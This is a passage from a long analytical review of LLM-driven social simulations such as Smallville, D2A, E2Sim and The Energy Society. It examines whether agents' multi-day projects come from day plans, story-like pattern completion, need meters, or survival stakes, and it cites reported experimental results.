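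Park and colleagues wanted this detail because a character who painted for four hours without moving would be unrealistic and dull. The detail also makes the character look dedicated, since we would expect a student absorbed in a piece to brainstorm, pause to recharge and add a final polish. But the model wrote those steps because the program prompted it to fill four hours.

Even Eddy's habit of walking may have started as filler in a schedule. When John comes home, he sees Eddy "taking a short walk around his workplace", which is almost the wording of the 4:05 step. But John sees him at 4:56, so the link is uncertain. If so, Eddy's explanation that walking gives him inspiration came after the habit.

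The small steps can also make the agents seem less human. In *Affordable Generative Agents*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge whether the activities of Smallville's agents came from a human or an AI. The average score was close to the middle of a five-point scale, and GPT-4's main reason for suspecting an AI was the excessive minute-by-minute detail.

### Continue or react

Once a plan exists, the program has the model decide only whether the agent should react to what it has just observed or continue with its plan, rather than what the agent should do now. An agent painting at an easel, for example, will keep observing the easel, but this is unlikely to lead the model to interrupt the painting.

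This change in the question is the best argument for the planning account. Eddy's agent keeps composing until 5 pm unless the model classifies an observation as worth reacting to. Suppose the program instead prompted the model every 15 minutes with an open question about what Eddy should do next, and the model had an independent 90 percent chance of choosing composing each time. Even with that strong inclination to compose, the chance that Eddy would continue through all sixteen quarter-hours would be 0.9¹⁶, or about 19 percent.

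When a simulated person reacts to an interruption, the program rewrites the rest of the plan, including parts that the interruption did not affect. Park and colleagues suggest that a later version could change only what needs changing. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) describes a design closer to that, in which the planner updates a list of coarse intentions when an episode ends or is interrupted.

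Yu and colleagues point out that agents meet more often in the 25-person town than in a three-person version, and that an agent adjusts its plan after a conversation starts. Schedules are therefore more likely to change in the larger town, where the party and the campaign took place.

### Within a block, across a day and across days

How much the planning procedure explains depends on how long the persistence lasts. Within a single block of the plan, the procedure nearly guarantees persistence. Unless something provokes a reaction, Eddy's agent will carry out the steps that the model listed under composing, even if they include a snack and a walk.

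Across a day, the plan guarantees persistence only if nothing interrupts it. It brings Eddy back to his composition at 1 pm after a morning of classes, which a model answering from moment to moment might not do. But if he stops to talk to someone at 11 am, the model has to write composing into a new plan. It probably will, because the agent summary mentions the project and the program may also retrieve the old plan from memory. In that case, the persistence comes from the summary and the memory stream rather than the planning procedure.

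The procedure does not guarantee persistence across days, because the program prompts the language model for a new plan each morning and does not keep a list of unfinished work. If Eddy composes again on Thursday, it is because the summary of his character or the account of Wednesday mentions the piece.

Isabella's party entered her plan for February 14th in the same way, through the text on her current situation. The tutorial *Hands-on LLM-based Agents* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a planning prompt for that day that contains this text. The resulting plan has her reviewing the final details at 7 am and cleaning up with the staff at 11 pm.

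The original run is a weak test of persistence across days because it lasted only two game days, so a project had to continue past just one night. Park and colleagues also tested agents without access to their plans, but they did so by interviewing the agents and did not run the town again.

### Holding an aim without choosing it

Critics of the planning account can reply that a schedule keeps an agent working toward an aim but isn't the source of that aim. *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design* (2025) builds this distinction into software. Its motivation module affects whether and why an agent starts something, while its planning module affects how the agent carries out an intention it already has. Smallville's planner only determined how Eddy would carry out his project, which was already in his agent summary.

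Defenders can answer that people also rely on schedules. A composer with a day job may reserve Saturday afternoons for her music so that she does not have to decide every hour whether she feels like working. We would not take her diary entry as evidence that she lacks commitment. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks an agent's persistence is fake simply because a written plan supports it.

The comparison is limited, though. The composer keeps a diary because she already wants to compose, and she can leave an afternoon blank. The Smallville program makes every agent plan the whole day, including those with no project, so a full afternoon is poor evidence that an agent has a project.

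A schedule can also keep an agent doing something that no longer makes sense. *IMPACT* (2026), which describes a simulation of a household in Pompeii, notes that agents with individual plans may carry out a social activity even when the other person has not arrived.

Still, planners can do more than schedule activities. In *AIvilization v0*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial society with an economy, schools and jobs. Their planner divides a long-term objective into parallel branches, such as production, trading and personal development, and each branch into sub-tasks. In one experiment, they told agents to produce high-technology goods while earning money and staying healthy, and compared three versions of the planner with 80 agents each. Agents with the full planner finished with an average education score of 20.90, compared with 6.39 for those without branches and 4.10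 for those without sub-tasks.

Fan and colleagues' description of the task does not mention studying. Studying makes later production more efficient, so it counts as a derived step, but it is a long-term investment that agents with the simpler planners mostly neglected. The planner thus influenced which activities the agents pursued as well as when. The designers may deserve some of the credit, since personal development is one of their examples of a branch.

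The advantage also depended on the task. When the only objective was to make computer chips, agents made an average of 6.14 chips with the full planner and 6.15 without branches. When the objective was to accumulate both wealth and education, agents without the sub-task stage scored 158 on education, compared with 125 for those with the full planner. The researchers gave the agents their objective in all of these experiments.

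### Simulations with a different planner

If a day plan keeps agents at their projects, agents without one should abandon their projects sooner. Kaiya, Naim and colleagues (2023) built agents without a day plan in *Lyfe Agents*. The model chooses a general activity, such as talking, and a subgoal, and the agent continues the activity until a time limit expires or the conversation becomes repetitive. Agents with this rule talked for an average of 70 seconds at a stretch. Agents that chose again at every step talked for 24 seconds, and Kaiya and colleagues call them "more fickle". This supports the planning account for activities as short as a conversation.

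In Kaiya and colleagues' murder mystery, however, persistence seems to have depended more on frequent reminders of the goal than on commitment to the current activity. A police officer had to find out which resident had killed a hotel guest. Letting agents choose a new activity at every step did not improve the officer's success rate, despite the extra cost, and Kaiya and colleagues do not report that it did serious harm. Removing a running summary of recent events, which emphasized whatever was relevant to the agent's goal, lowered the success rate dramatically. Without the summary, agents often forgot what they were doing. But the officer had only about 15 minutes to solve the case, so the experiment cannot show whether a project would last for days without a schedule.

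Yu and colleagues kept the daily plan but had the model break fewer of its entries into steps. If a new entry closely resembles an old one (cosine similarity above 0.97) and the necessary objects are available, their program reuses the old steps. Klaus's "morning routine" can therefore use the steps the model wrote earlier for "getting ready for the day". Over two game days in Smallville, between 12 and 17 agents knew about Isabella's party and between 4 and 12 knew about Sam's candidacy, compared with 13 and 8 in the original run. News of both evidently spread without the model writing every small step anew.

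After many runs with three agents, Yu and colleagues found that the agents stopped producing new kinds of activity and that their activities closely matched their profiles. To get more variety, the researchers inserted random memories into the prompts. When the memory was that the toilet was idle, an agent named Isabella decided to clean it before her party guests arrived. The random memory changed her plan for the day, but the new task still served the party.

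Unlike Smallville's basic procedure, some other designs routinely give the planner the agent's earlier plans. In *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of urban travel, the planner receives the previous day's plan, a reflection on that day, and a longer-term reflection that includes upcoming events. *A Visualized Framework for Event Cooperation with Generative Agents* describes a planner that draws on the agent's earlier daily plans.

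Some recent city simulations leave parts of the day open. According to *CitySim* (2025), earlier work had neglected how agents form and adapt long-term goals. In a reimplementation of the CitySim planner described in *When Plausible Is Not Realistic* (2026), the program schedules sleep and work first, then meals and washing, and the model chooses an activity for each remaining gap when that gap begins. A separate module revises the agent's long-term goals monthly. In *CityReal* (2026), an agent forms an intention, such as running errands near the station, at the start of an open block, and the program later determines whether to continue, revise, complete or replace it. Both schedules leave time for a project, but the project has to come from outside the schedule.

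### Sixty days with stored goals

*E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on projects that last many days. It simulated ten characters for 60 days, with six time slots a day. The program stores "Stage Goals", such as submitting a paper, separately from what a character does in any one slot. In each slot, the model can select an existing goal, propose a new one or select none. A goal that isn't selected stays active and keeps its progress, and the program closes it only on evidence that the character has met its conditions. This protects a project overnight, whereas Smallville's planner protected it only within a block.

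The researchers still needed a lower level of planning. In early trials, characters that acted directly on their multi-day goals finished months of research in days. The model therefore turns each goal into a smaller task that fits the current slot.

Gong and colleagues compared this system with four simpler methods in which the model wrote the characters' actions directly. Three of these methods produced a whole day for all ten characters at once, and two of those three had the full history in the prompt. Between 60.5 and 73.5 percent of the actions from the simpler methods were near-duplicates, compared with 22.3 percent in the full system. This is the same problem as Klaus's lunches, but over weeks, and neither writing a whole day at once nor including the full history solved it.

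The comparison does not isolate the stored goals, because the full system also had features such as random outside events. A language model judged which actions were near-duplicates, and the researchers ran each method only once. A second experiment is more specific. Starting from day 60, they continued the simulation for two weeks with and without the creation of new Stage Goals:

| | New goals allowed | No new goals |
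|---|---|---|
| Slots in which a character had no active project, days 68 to 74 | 1% | 30% |
| Average length of a new series of related actions | 8.7 actions | 2.0 actions |
| Consistency score, out of 100 | 53.6 | 58.5 |

Existing goals kept most characters busy at first, and the gaps appeared later as those goals ran out. One character went from organizing cover for colleagues' breaks to taking one break after another. The consistency score rose as this happened, so a character can become more consistent while running out of things to do.

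In this system, projects survive from day to day because the program stores them, but a character will run out of projects unless the model keeps proposing new ones. The model bases its proposals on the character's situation, recent observations and a long-term aspiration that stays fixed throughout the run, such as becoming a professor. A student's new plan to submit a paper could therefore still derive from an aim the student had on the first day.

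## The case that the model is continuing a familiar story

The model, not a designer, wrote the snack and the walk into Eddy Lin's afternoon. The fourth explanation of lasting projects is that the model also draws their plots from the human writing it was trained on. If the prompt describes a cafe owner who wants to throw a Valentine's Day party, the model writes what usually happens in accounts of such parties. Smallville's party had invitations, decorations and a date with a secret crush, all of which are common in those accounts.

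### Simulators, role play and pattern completion

*Simulators* (janus, 2022), an essay on the GPT models, gives an early and influential version of this view. Its pseudonymous author compares such a model to the laws of physics, which govern everything a student does in an exam but do not want the student to pass. janus calls the network a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. A character can have wishes and make plans, but the network would just as readily produce a character with the opposite wishes. It might also put an obstacle in a character's way because stories contain obstacles. One of janus's examples is the ambitious villain ruined by overconfidence. This pattern is predictable in fiction, so a model that predicts fiction well will write it, even though it is bad for the villain.

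*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) takes a similar view of chatbots. A convincingly played character can appear to have goals, but the chatbot does not act "for itself". The paper adds that this distinction starts to look moot once the role play affects the real world, for instance through email. The agents in AI Digest's log, which were trying to bring real people to a real park, are closer to that case than Smallville's residents, who can only move around a game map.

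The same view can apply to ChatGPT, whose model ran Smallville. Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators* discusses another blogger's suggestion that ChatGPT is a text predictor playing a character called the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant. If so, Isabella is a part played by that assistant, which would explain why she accepted almost every suggestion for her party.

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a procedure. Their program has the model answer three questions in order: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person the character is, and what such a person does in such a situation. The last answer becomes the character's action.

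Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) present the newest version, a worked-out theory, in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. In their example, a character named Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table. The program retrieves two memories, that Alice is hungry and that she likes apples, and asks the model what she does next. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If the program also retrieves a memory that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. If there is a plate on the table instead of a banana, the program doesn't need to retrieve a memory that plates are inedible, because the model's training already covers what people do with plates.

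On this view, an agent's memories are part of the text that the model continues, so the story account and the memory account can both be true. They differ over how much of a project comes from the agent's memories and how much from the model's training.

Leibo and colleagues also offer pattern completion as a theory of how people decide. If they are right, tracing Isabella's party to a familiar pattern would not make it less of a project, since people's plans for parties would come from the same source. That is a large claim about people, and we cannot test it by simulating a party.

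Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, apply the approach in Concordia, a software library for such simulations. Concordia's characters act by completing patterns from their identity and experience, without needing a numerical reward to maximize. The researchers recommend the library both to social scientists who want a realistic model and to writers who want a good story. They now prefer the word "actor" to "agent", but only because they expect "agent" to become the name for a type of tech product.

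Three kinds of evidence would favor the story account over its competitors. Simulations that start with different characters and places should drift toward the same plots. Simulations should also contain details that nobody wrote into them. And when the description of a situation conflicts with the program's actual rules, agents should act on the description.

### Plots that recur

Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, measured how alike model-written stories are. In one example, they gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which the narrator asks a policeman the way to the station. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled that ending. The policeman told the narrator to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mentioned a bakery as a landmark.

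For the main study, the researchers cut each story off at successive points and had a model write 20 continuations from each point. They then counted how many of the 20 contained something similar to a given later passage of the original story. If *p* is the share of continuations that did, the passage scores −log *p* at that point. Its final score is an average that gives more weight to the earlier cuts. A passage scores 0.69 if half of the continuations at every cut contain something similar, and 3.0 if one in 20 does.

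In one human-written story from the study, the residents of an apartment building find notes reading "DUCK!" under their doors, and the last neighbor to come out holds up one that reads "Goose." The passage where the neighbors chat in the corridor scored 3.00, and the ending scored 13.82.

Human-written stories scored far higher than those by GPT-4 and Llama 3. GPT-4's continuations also repeated plot elements from Llama 3's stories almost as often as Llama 3's own continuations did, so the two models used many of the same plot elements. However, prompts that led GPT-4 to write predictable stories tended to have the same effect on people, with a correlation of 0.48. A human writer would probably plot a Valentine's Day party in a cafe much as a model would.

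Reruns of Smallville cannot settle whether the model tends to produce a particular plot. The party took place in all three ordinary runs by Choi and colleagues, but each run began with the same characters and the same seeded intention, so the character descriptions explain the repetition just as well as the model's training does.

A better test uses many unrelated stories. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 20 recent English short stories and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts, chosen so that the models could neither continue them from memory nor recognize their masked names. They stopped each story 50 to 70 percent of the way through and turned its characters into agents with descriptions, motivations and memories. Six models from 2026 then continued each story through these agents, and no part of the program steered the plot.

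The 240 replays differed from the human authors' versions in similar ways. They were flatter and cooler, and they left the central conflict open. On a seven-point mood scale, the standard deviation of the endings across stories was 2.11 for the authors' versions and between 0.72 and 1.11 for the models' versions. The authors resolved the central tension in 39 of the 40 stories, while only seven replays ended with a character achieving a goal. In one script, a secretary is offered a deal that would save her cousin. In the original she accepts, and two years later the couple are engaged, but in all six models' versions she neither accepts nor refuses.

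A common drift across unrelated stories suggests that the drift came partly from the models. But a stalemate is not a stock plot, since in familiar stories the party takes place and the candidate wins or loses. Xu and colleagues found the opposite fault when GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote whole stories, which often rushed to an abrupt resolution. The comparison is loose because the two studies used models of different generations. The results may differ because a prompt for a whole story calls for an ending, whereas a simulation prompts the model for one character's next action at a time.

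Zhang and colleagues attribute the drift to the models' caution. At each important decision, they removed most of the character's description, leaving the name, location and factual memories, and had the model choose again. The description supported about three-quarters of the choices made without it. When a choice conflicted with the description, it was more often too mild than too forceful. The models therefore seem to have supplied a default temperament more than a default plot, which also fits Isabella's agreeableness.

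### Details from outside the town

Yuriko thought her neighbor Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, which is by an 18th-century economist of the same name. Park and colleagues attribute the mistake to the language model's general knowledge. No single fact in the training text explains Isabella's claim that Sam was about to make an announcement, but candidates in news reports and fiction often make announcements.

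Takata and colleagues' agents went further and talked about caves and treasure, though their grid was empty. In all three cases, the model added material that neither the designers nor the agents' experiences had supplied. A planning procedure cannot explain these additions, because it arranges activities and has no content of its own.

A designer's choice of words can still lead the model to invent a detail, as the name Adam Smith did. One could test this by renaming the character, rerunning Smallville and checking whether he is still described as an economist. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

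None of these inventions is a project. The announcement could have led to one if Isabella had asked Sam about it and he had started writing a speech, but the speech would still have served the candidacy the designers gave him. Mei Lin's invented neighbors led only to a reminder about grocery shopping. Of the explanations considered so far, the story account identifies the richest source of material for new aims, because the model's training text contains far more than any designer could write.

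### Descriptions and rules

Smallville's college dormitory has a bathroom for one person at a time, but some agents went in while somebody else was inside. Park and colleagues explain that dormitory bathrooms usually have room for several people, and suggest calling this one a "one-person bathroom" instead. A few agents also entered shops after they had closed around five.

These errors fit the story account, because the agents behaved as people do in a typical dormitory. But they are weak evidence, because nobody had told the agents the rule, and any newcomer might make the same mistake once.

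*Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) describes an experiment with a sharper conflict. Some of the 540 agents went bankrupt because they held back from a supposedly scarce resource that the program would have given them in full. The researchers do not rule out other explanations.

Agents could also move away from a typical choice because of something they learned in the town. Many residents of Smallville had lunch at the cafe at first, but some switched to the bar after they found out about it. The designers had meant the bar for evenings and thought lunching there made the agents less believable.

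### How the guests learned the time and place

A novelist can bring five guests to a cafe without writing any invitations, because the novelist knows about the party. Smallville's program does not give the model that overview, since the prompt for Klaus's 14 February plan contains Klaus's memories but not Isabella's. From its training alone, the model could guess that a town might hold a Valentine's Day party, and even that it would be in the evening, but it could not work out that Isabella was hosting one at Hobbs Cafe at 5 pm.

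Klaus did have this information. He said in his interview that Isabella had invited him to a party at Hobbs Cafe on 14 February, and his memory stream contained the conversation where he heard about it. The interview question, "Did you know there is a Valentine's Day party?", gave the agents most of the story, but 12 of the 25 said they had not known about the party. Park and colleagues report that agents who lacked a memory generally admitted it, and that they embellished real knowledge more often than they invented whole events.

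The experiment with eight small events in *A Visualized Framework for Event Cooperation with Generative Agents* supports the same conclusion. The model's expectations about dinners and comedy nights should have been the same in both versions. But the grades fell when only the host knew about the event at the start, so those expectations did not make up for the missing information.

The story account therefore explains what agents do with information better than how they get it. Training can explain why Isabella's wish led to invitations and decorations and why Maria used the party to ask Klaus out, but the recorded conversations explain why the guests went to the right cafe on the right afternoon.

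Both sources shaped the agents' plans in Choi and colleagues' newspaper experiment. The article about swine flu reached the agents through their memories, but they responded to it as people do in accounts of epidemics, by staying at home and postponing parties. The diabetes awareness event that Isabella planned after the other article is just as familiar.

### Whether the model represents a character's goals

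janus argues that predicting how a story continues takes more than copying a script. Human writing is full of people pursuing aims, often in situations that differ from any earlier text, so a model that keeps improving at prediction has to learn how goal-directed behavior works.

Suppose Isabella goes to buy paper hearts and the shop has sold out. A model that had learned only a fixed list of party preparations might have her hang the hearts anyway. To write that she buys red balloons instead, a model would need to keep track of what the hearts were for. In that sense, the model may represent Isabella's goal even if the network has no desire for the party to happen. This would help explain why the steps derived from it fit together, though the goal itself would still come from her starting memories.

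Zhang and colleagues' results partly support this reply, because describing what a character wanted and valued changed some of the character's choices in the direction the description called for. When the description called for crossing a line, for example by using threats, theft or deception, the character did so in 80 percent of cases with the description in the prompt and 66 percent without it.

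A model can state a character's goals accurately without acting on them. The character Isolde Varne places her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She confirmed this in every interview during the replay and received full marks for staying in character, but when a decision called for force, she backed down, just as the model did without her description. Across all the characters, a high interview score did not predict that the description had more influence on the character's actions.

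A stronger test would give agents goals for which there is no familiar story. For example, Isabella could start with the intention to have every chair in Hobbs Cafe facing north by 5 pm on 14 February. If she recruited helpers and worked around obstacles as well as she did for the party, a familiar story would be a poor explanation of her behavior. If she did badly, that explanation would gain support.

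Researchers could also look for a pattern of activity in the network that corresponds to the party goal, and alter it during a run. If Isabella's invitations, shopping and decorating all changed together, that would suggest a single represented goal was guiding them. If only one changed, the model would more likely be producing each from a separate association with parties.

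## The case that agents need something at stake: built-in needs, emotions and survival

If nobody had come to Isabella's party, she would have been no worse off. The program would have stored an observation of an empty cafe and had the model plan her next day, 15 February. The fifth explanation of lasting projects starts from this lack of consequences. It holds that a language model has no motives to give its characters, so designers have to supply them. *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) argues that psychological states motivate human behavior and that this connection is "largely absent" in a plain language model. *Project Sid*, which simulates societies in the game Minecraft, likewise acknowledges that its agents lack innate drives.

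Smallville had no built-in needs, so nothing in the program would have made Isabella want company. That can explain why the designers had to plant the idea of her party, though such needs cannot explain how the party came about.

Computer games dealt with this problem long before language models. In a video on The Sims, the game critic Mark Brown lists the eight "motives" that drive each character, including hunger, energy, fun and social contact. Each motive runs from −100 to +100 and falls at its own rate. PC Gamer's *Will Wright says the original Sims AI was actually too good* describes how these needs lead to actions. Every object sends out a signal for the need it can meet, so a hungry character goes to the fridge and a tired one to bed. Wright, the lead designer, based this partly on ants following scent trails. In early versions, the characters looked after themselves so well that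 almost anything the player did made their lives worse. The developers had to weaken the system by making characters pick at random from their top priorities.

### How a need reaches the prompt

Wang, Chiu and Chiu (2023), in *Humanoid Agents*, added meters of this kind to the Smallville design. Their agents still plan the whole day and break the plan into steps, but each also has five needs: fullness, fun, health, social contact and energy. Each need is a number from 0 to 10. Energy starts the day at 10 and the others at 5. A needs module, the code that tracks these numbers, then works in four steps:

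1. The number decays. If an activity does not satisfy a need, that need has a set chance of falling by one. Over five hours, fullness and health fall by 1 on average, social contact and fun by 4, and energy by 5.
2. It crosses a threshold. At 3 or below, the program turns the number into words. An agent with a social score of 3 is "slightly lonely", at 2 it is "lonely", at 1 "very lonely" and at 0 "extremely lonely".
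3. The words enter the prompt, along with the rest of the day's plan. The model decides whether the agent should change the plan and, if so, rewrites it.
4. An action restores the number. After each activity, the program asks the model whether it involved, for example, interacting with other people. A yes adds one point.

Suppose Ana, the invented baker, starts work alone at 6 am and her social score falls at the average rate of one point every 75 minutes.

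| Time | Social score | Words in the prompt | What Ana does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | 5 | None | Bakes alone |
| 8:30 | 3 | Slightly lonely | Keeps to her plan |
| 9:45 | 2 | Lonely | Changes her plan and visits a neighbor |
| 10:00 | 3 | Slightly lonely | Stays to chat |
| 10:15 | 4 | None | Goes back to baking |

Nobody told Ana to visit her neighbor that morning, and the visit was not in her plan. A schedule or a description alone might never have produced it. The visit also relieves her loneliness, so at 10:15 the prompt no longer mentions it. If Ana bakes alone again, the loneliness will return at about 11:30. The meter can repeat this cycle through the day, but it stores only a number. If Ana thought of a weekly supper club while she was lonely, her memory stream or her plan would have to preserve the idea.

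### What the meters changed

To test each need, Wang and colleagues ran eight characters through a simulated day that began with only that need set to zero. The characters were John and Eddy Lin from Smallville and six from the television comedies *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. The researchers then compared the time each character spent satisfying the need with the time it spent doing so on a normal day.

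| Need set to zero | Average change in time spent satisfying it |
|---|---|
| Health | +156% |
| Energy | +56% |
| Fullness | +35% |
| Social contact | +12% |
| Fun | −9% |

The meters clearly affected behavior, but not reliably. Rachel Greene from *Friends*, for example, spent 45 percent less time eating on the day she woke up extremely hungry. The fun and social meters had little effect, partly because the agents already spent 11 of their 18 waking hours on things they enjoyed and almost 9 in company, so those meters soon refilled.

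The model also overestimated how often activities filled them. For one day in the Lins' lives, it classified 34 percent of activities as improving the agent's own physical health, while human raters put the figure at 4.9 percent. When John Lin handled other people's medication at his pharmacy, the program counted this toward his own health. It is hard to say that John's health was at stake if he could restore it by serving customers. The only penalty for an empty meter in this system is a change in the wording of the next prompt.

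Emotions worked in a similar way. When Wang and colleagues kept a character angry all day, it spent an average of 3.75 more hours on activities that expressed anger, such as going for a run to release it. When they kept characters happy, the characters spent slightly less time on cheerful activities, and some worked more. Joey Tribbiani, an actor, practiced acting more, and Sheldon Cooper, a physicist, did more research. Wang and colleagues suggest that happiness may free an agent to pursue longer-term goals.

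Joey's acting and Sheldon's research are the closest this experiment comes to lasting projects, and they grew when nothing was bothering the characters. Both pursuits are also predictable from the characters' descriptions, which the researchers had ChatGPT write from fan websites, so they could have arisen without the need meters.

### Desires in place of a plan

*Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy* (2024) gives desires a larger role. In Humanoid Agents, they interrupt a plan. In this system, called D2A, they replace it. An agent has eleven desires, each with a current value and an expected value that reflects the character's profile. At every step the model proposes three activities, imagines how each would change the desires, and selects the one that should satisfy them best. The researchers measure what is still missing as follows:

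dissatisfaction = sum over all desires of max(expected value − current value, 0)

A desire with an expected value of 8 and a current value of 5 adds 3 to the agent's total dissatisfaction. A desire with an expected value of 4 and a current value of 6 adds nothing, because a surplus does not count. When all of an agent's desires have reached their expected values, its dissatisfaction is zero, and no activity can reduce it further until a current value decays below its expected value.

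The main character, Alice, lives in a closed four-room house. GPT-4o judged the activities D2A produced for her more human-like than those of three other kinds of agent: one that reasoned before each action, one that derived its activities from motivations in the profile, and one that worked through a list of tasks. D2A also kept dissatisfaction lower than the others did in an eight-step test with random starting values. This second result is less impressive because the researchers scored the other agents on desire values those agents could not see.

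A 12-step test compared D2A with people. Three human volunteers read a description of the house and wrote down what they would do there in the morning. Their activities reduced dissatisfaction more than any agent's did. D2A came closest to them but did not clearly beat the other agents. The volunteers could plan a sensible morning in Alice's house without seeing her numbers, and language models without a needs module largely could too. This fits the story account, since human writing contains many descriptions of ordinary mornings.

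The test most relevant to lasting projects added a planner that set out the agent's next few hours. Over 42 steps, the agent with the planner satisfied its desires slightly less well than the one without it. The researchers suggest that it tended to stick to its plan even after its desires had changed. That is a fault when agents are scored on how well they meet their present desires, but a project that lasts for days depends on sticking to a plan. A student writing a thesis sometimes has to keep working while hungry, bored or lonely.

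D2A's agents also attended a party in Central Park, where they talked and played games. The designers had set up the party, its activities and two other guests, so the agents only had to join in.

### Needs in a city of ten thousand

Piao and colleagues simulated over 10,000 agents and about five million interactions. The agents' emotions and needs influence where they travel, what work they do, what they buy and whom they talk to. The researchers used the simulation to study five issues, including political polarization, a universal basic income and the effects of a hurricane, and report that the results agreed with real-world findings.

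This is evidence that agents with needs can respond plausibly to events that researchers introduce. It is not much evidence that agents have projects, because agreement in the aggregate does not require any single agent to have one. Van Duijn and colleagues note that running so many agents also required "stricter control of agent behavior".

In their comparison with earlier simulations, Piao and colleagues give "organizing a party without external prompts" as an example of highly autonomous behavior and cite Smallville and D2A, but researchers had supplied the party in both.

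*Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design*, which shares some of its researchers with AgentSociety, gives a formula for physical needs. Here a high number means an urgent need:

need now = the smaller of (maximum) and (previous need + natural increase − amount satisfied by the last action)

If hunger was 6, rose by 1 and fell by 4 after the last action, it is now 3. For social needs, the model instead estimates how much each event, such as criticism in a group, changes the agent's need for belonging or safety. The agent then considers several possible responses, and the program chooses the one with the highest combined score for the agent's own preference, social approval and feasibility. In principle, this is a better starting point for a project than a clock, because a specific snub could prompt a specific response.

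The researchers also tested the motivation module on more routine behavior, comparing agents' movements with those of 159 people in Beijing over seven days. They report that errors in the coherence of movement grew by up to ten times without the module. This is strong evidence that needs help an agent keep plausible habits, but it doesn't show that they help an agent pursue a project.

### An economy where thinking costs energy

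A need matters more if an agent can be shut down for neglecting it. Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, built a simulation in which five agents, each running on a different small open model, pay for every token, or piece of a word, they generate:

cost = 0.015 × number of tokens × √(model size)

A 4,000-token answer uses about 120 units of energy for a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and about 180 for one with 9 billion. An agent gains 200, 500 or 800 units for answering an exam question correctly, depending on its difficulty, and nothing for a wrong answer. It can also donate energy or stay idle. An agent whose energy reaches zero is deactivated, and only a donation can reactivate it.

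The prompt makes survival the agent's primary motivation and adds a goal. The goal is to maximize the agent's own energy in the competitive version and the total energy of all the agents in the cooperative version. Hansen and colleagues ran each version five times for 30 rounds.

| | Competitive goal | Cooperative goal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most generous agent's actions that were donations | 0% | 29% |
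| Runs in which that agent was deactivated | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Average rounds active, model of size 8 | 14.0 | 19.2 |
| Average rounds active, model of size 9 | 5.2 | 10.4 |

Under the competitive goal, no agent gave anything away. Under the cooperative goal, the smaller models kept giving energy to revive the two larger ones, which used far more than they earned, and some of the donors ran out themselves. The threat of deactivation was the same in both versions. Changing the sentence that stated the goal turned self-preservation into self-sacrifice, which suggests that the agents treated survival as one more instruction and weighed it against the others.

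The agents donated as a step toward their goals. When Hansen and colleagues charged all models the same price per token, no agent ran out of energy and none donated under either goal. Agents rarely harmed one another, even when they would have lost little by it. When they could ruin a job for everyone else, only one agent did so, four times across all runs, in the competitive version.

The threat of deactivation alone did not teach agents caution; they also needed a memory of past rounds. In the competitive version, removing that memory raised the share of hard questions they chose from 38 to 57 percent and made their chances of survival more erratic.

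Each version had only five runs, and Hansen and colleagues warn that different wording could change the behavior considerably. The design also leaves agents almost no room to pursue a project, because each job begins and ends in one round and an agent carries forward only its energy and a short record of what happened. The most sustained activity available to an agent is repeatedly rescuing a colleague.

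### Predictors and parties

Downes and colleagues make the most general argument that agents need something at stake. They call language-model agents "predictors, not parties". A model learns to predict text about events whose outcomes don't affect it. Text usually records what someone did and what followed, but not what would have happened if they had acted differently. A model can therefore learn to describe people's interests fluently without learning to act on any of its own.

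Downes and colleagues accept that groups of language-model agents form conventions and spread information, since neither requires any agent to have an interest in the outcome. News of Isabella's party could therefore spread through Smallville without such an interest. Their objection applies to behavior that makes sense only when an agent could gain at the others' expense, such as bargaining or cheating on a shared agreement. Smallville's mayoral campaign fits that description better than the party does, because only one candidate can become mayor, but Sam had nothing to lose if he was beaten.

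They also cite a finding that bears on Isabella's habit of agreeing to everything, which Park and colleagues suspected came from instruction tuning. In the open model Llama-3-8B, the tendency to cooperate was stronger before instruction tuning than after it, which suggests that the tendency comes from the original training on human text. The finding covers only one model and one game.

The pilot experiment used 540 agents, split equally among Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. They played in groups of four for eight periods. In each period, an agent could withdraw up to 36 units from a store of materials that the prompt described as shared and slow to refill. One version of the prompt told only the story. Another stated the payoffs, but nothing carried over between periods. In a third, each agent had a reserve of 50 units, used 20 per period for upkeep, and left the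 game permanently if the reserve reached zero. Upkeep for eight periods took 160 units, so an agent with a reserve had to withdraw at least 110 in total, or 13.75 per period on average.

Afterwards, the surviving agents said how much they would take at each of ten possible levels of withdrawal by the others. Lasting consequences changed these answers in two of the three model families. When the others took little, Llama agents without a reserve said they would take 30 units or more, while those with one said about 18, close to what they needed to cover their costs. Nova agents' answers fell by an average of 8.8 units, and Claude's did not change.

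During play, however, many agents with a reserve failed to protect it. Insolvency eliminated 22 percent of the Claude agents, 25 percent of the Llama agents and 32 percent of the Nova agents. They had withdrawn too little, although the program granted every request in full and taking more would have harmed nobody. Nova's agents increased their withdrawals as the game went on, but often too late. None of the agents that completed the final questions chose to take the maximum regardless of what the others did, whereas in comparable experiments with people, about 30 percent contribute nothing and benefit from what others contribute.

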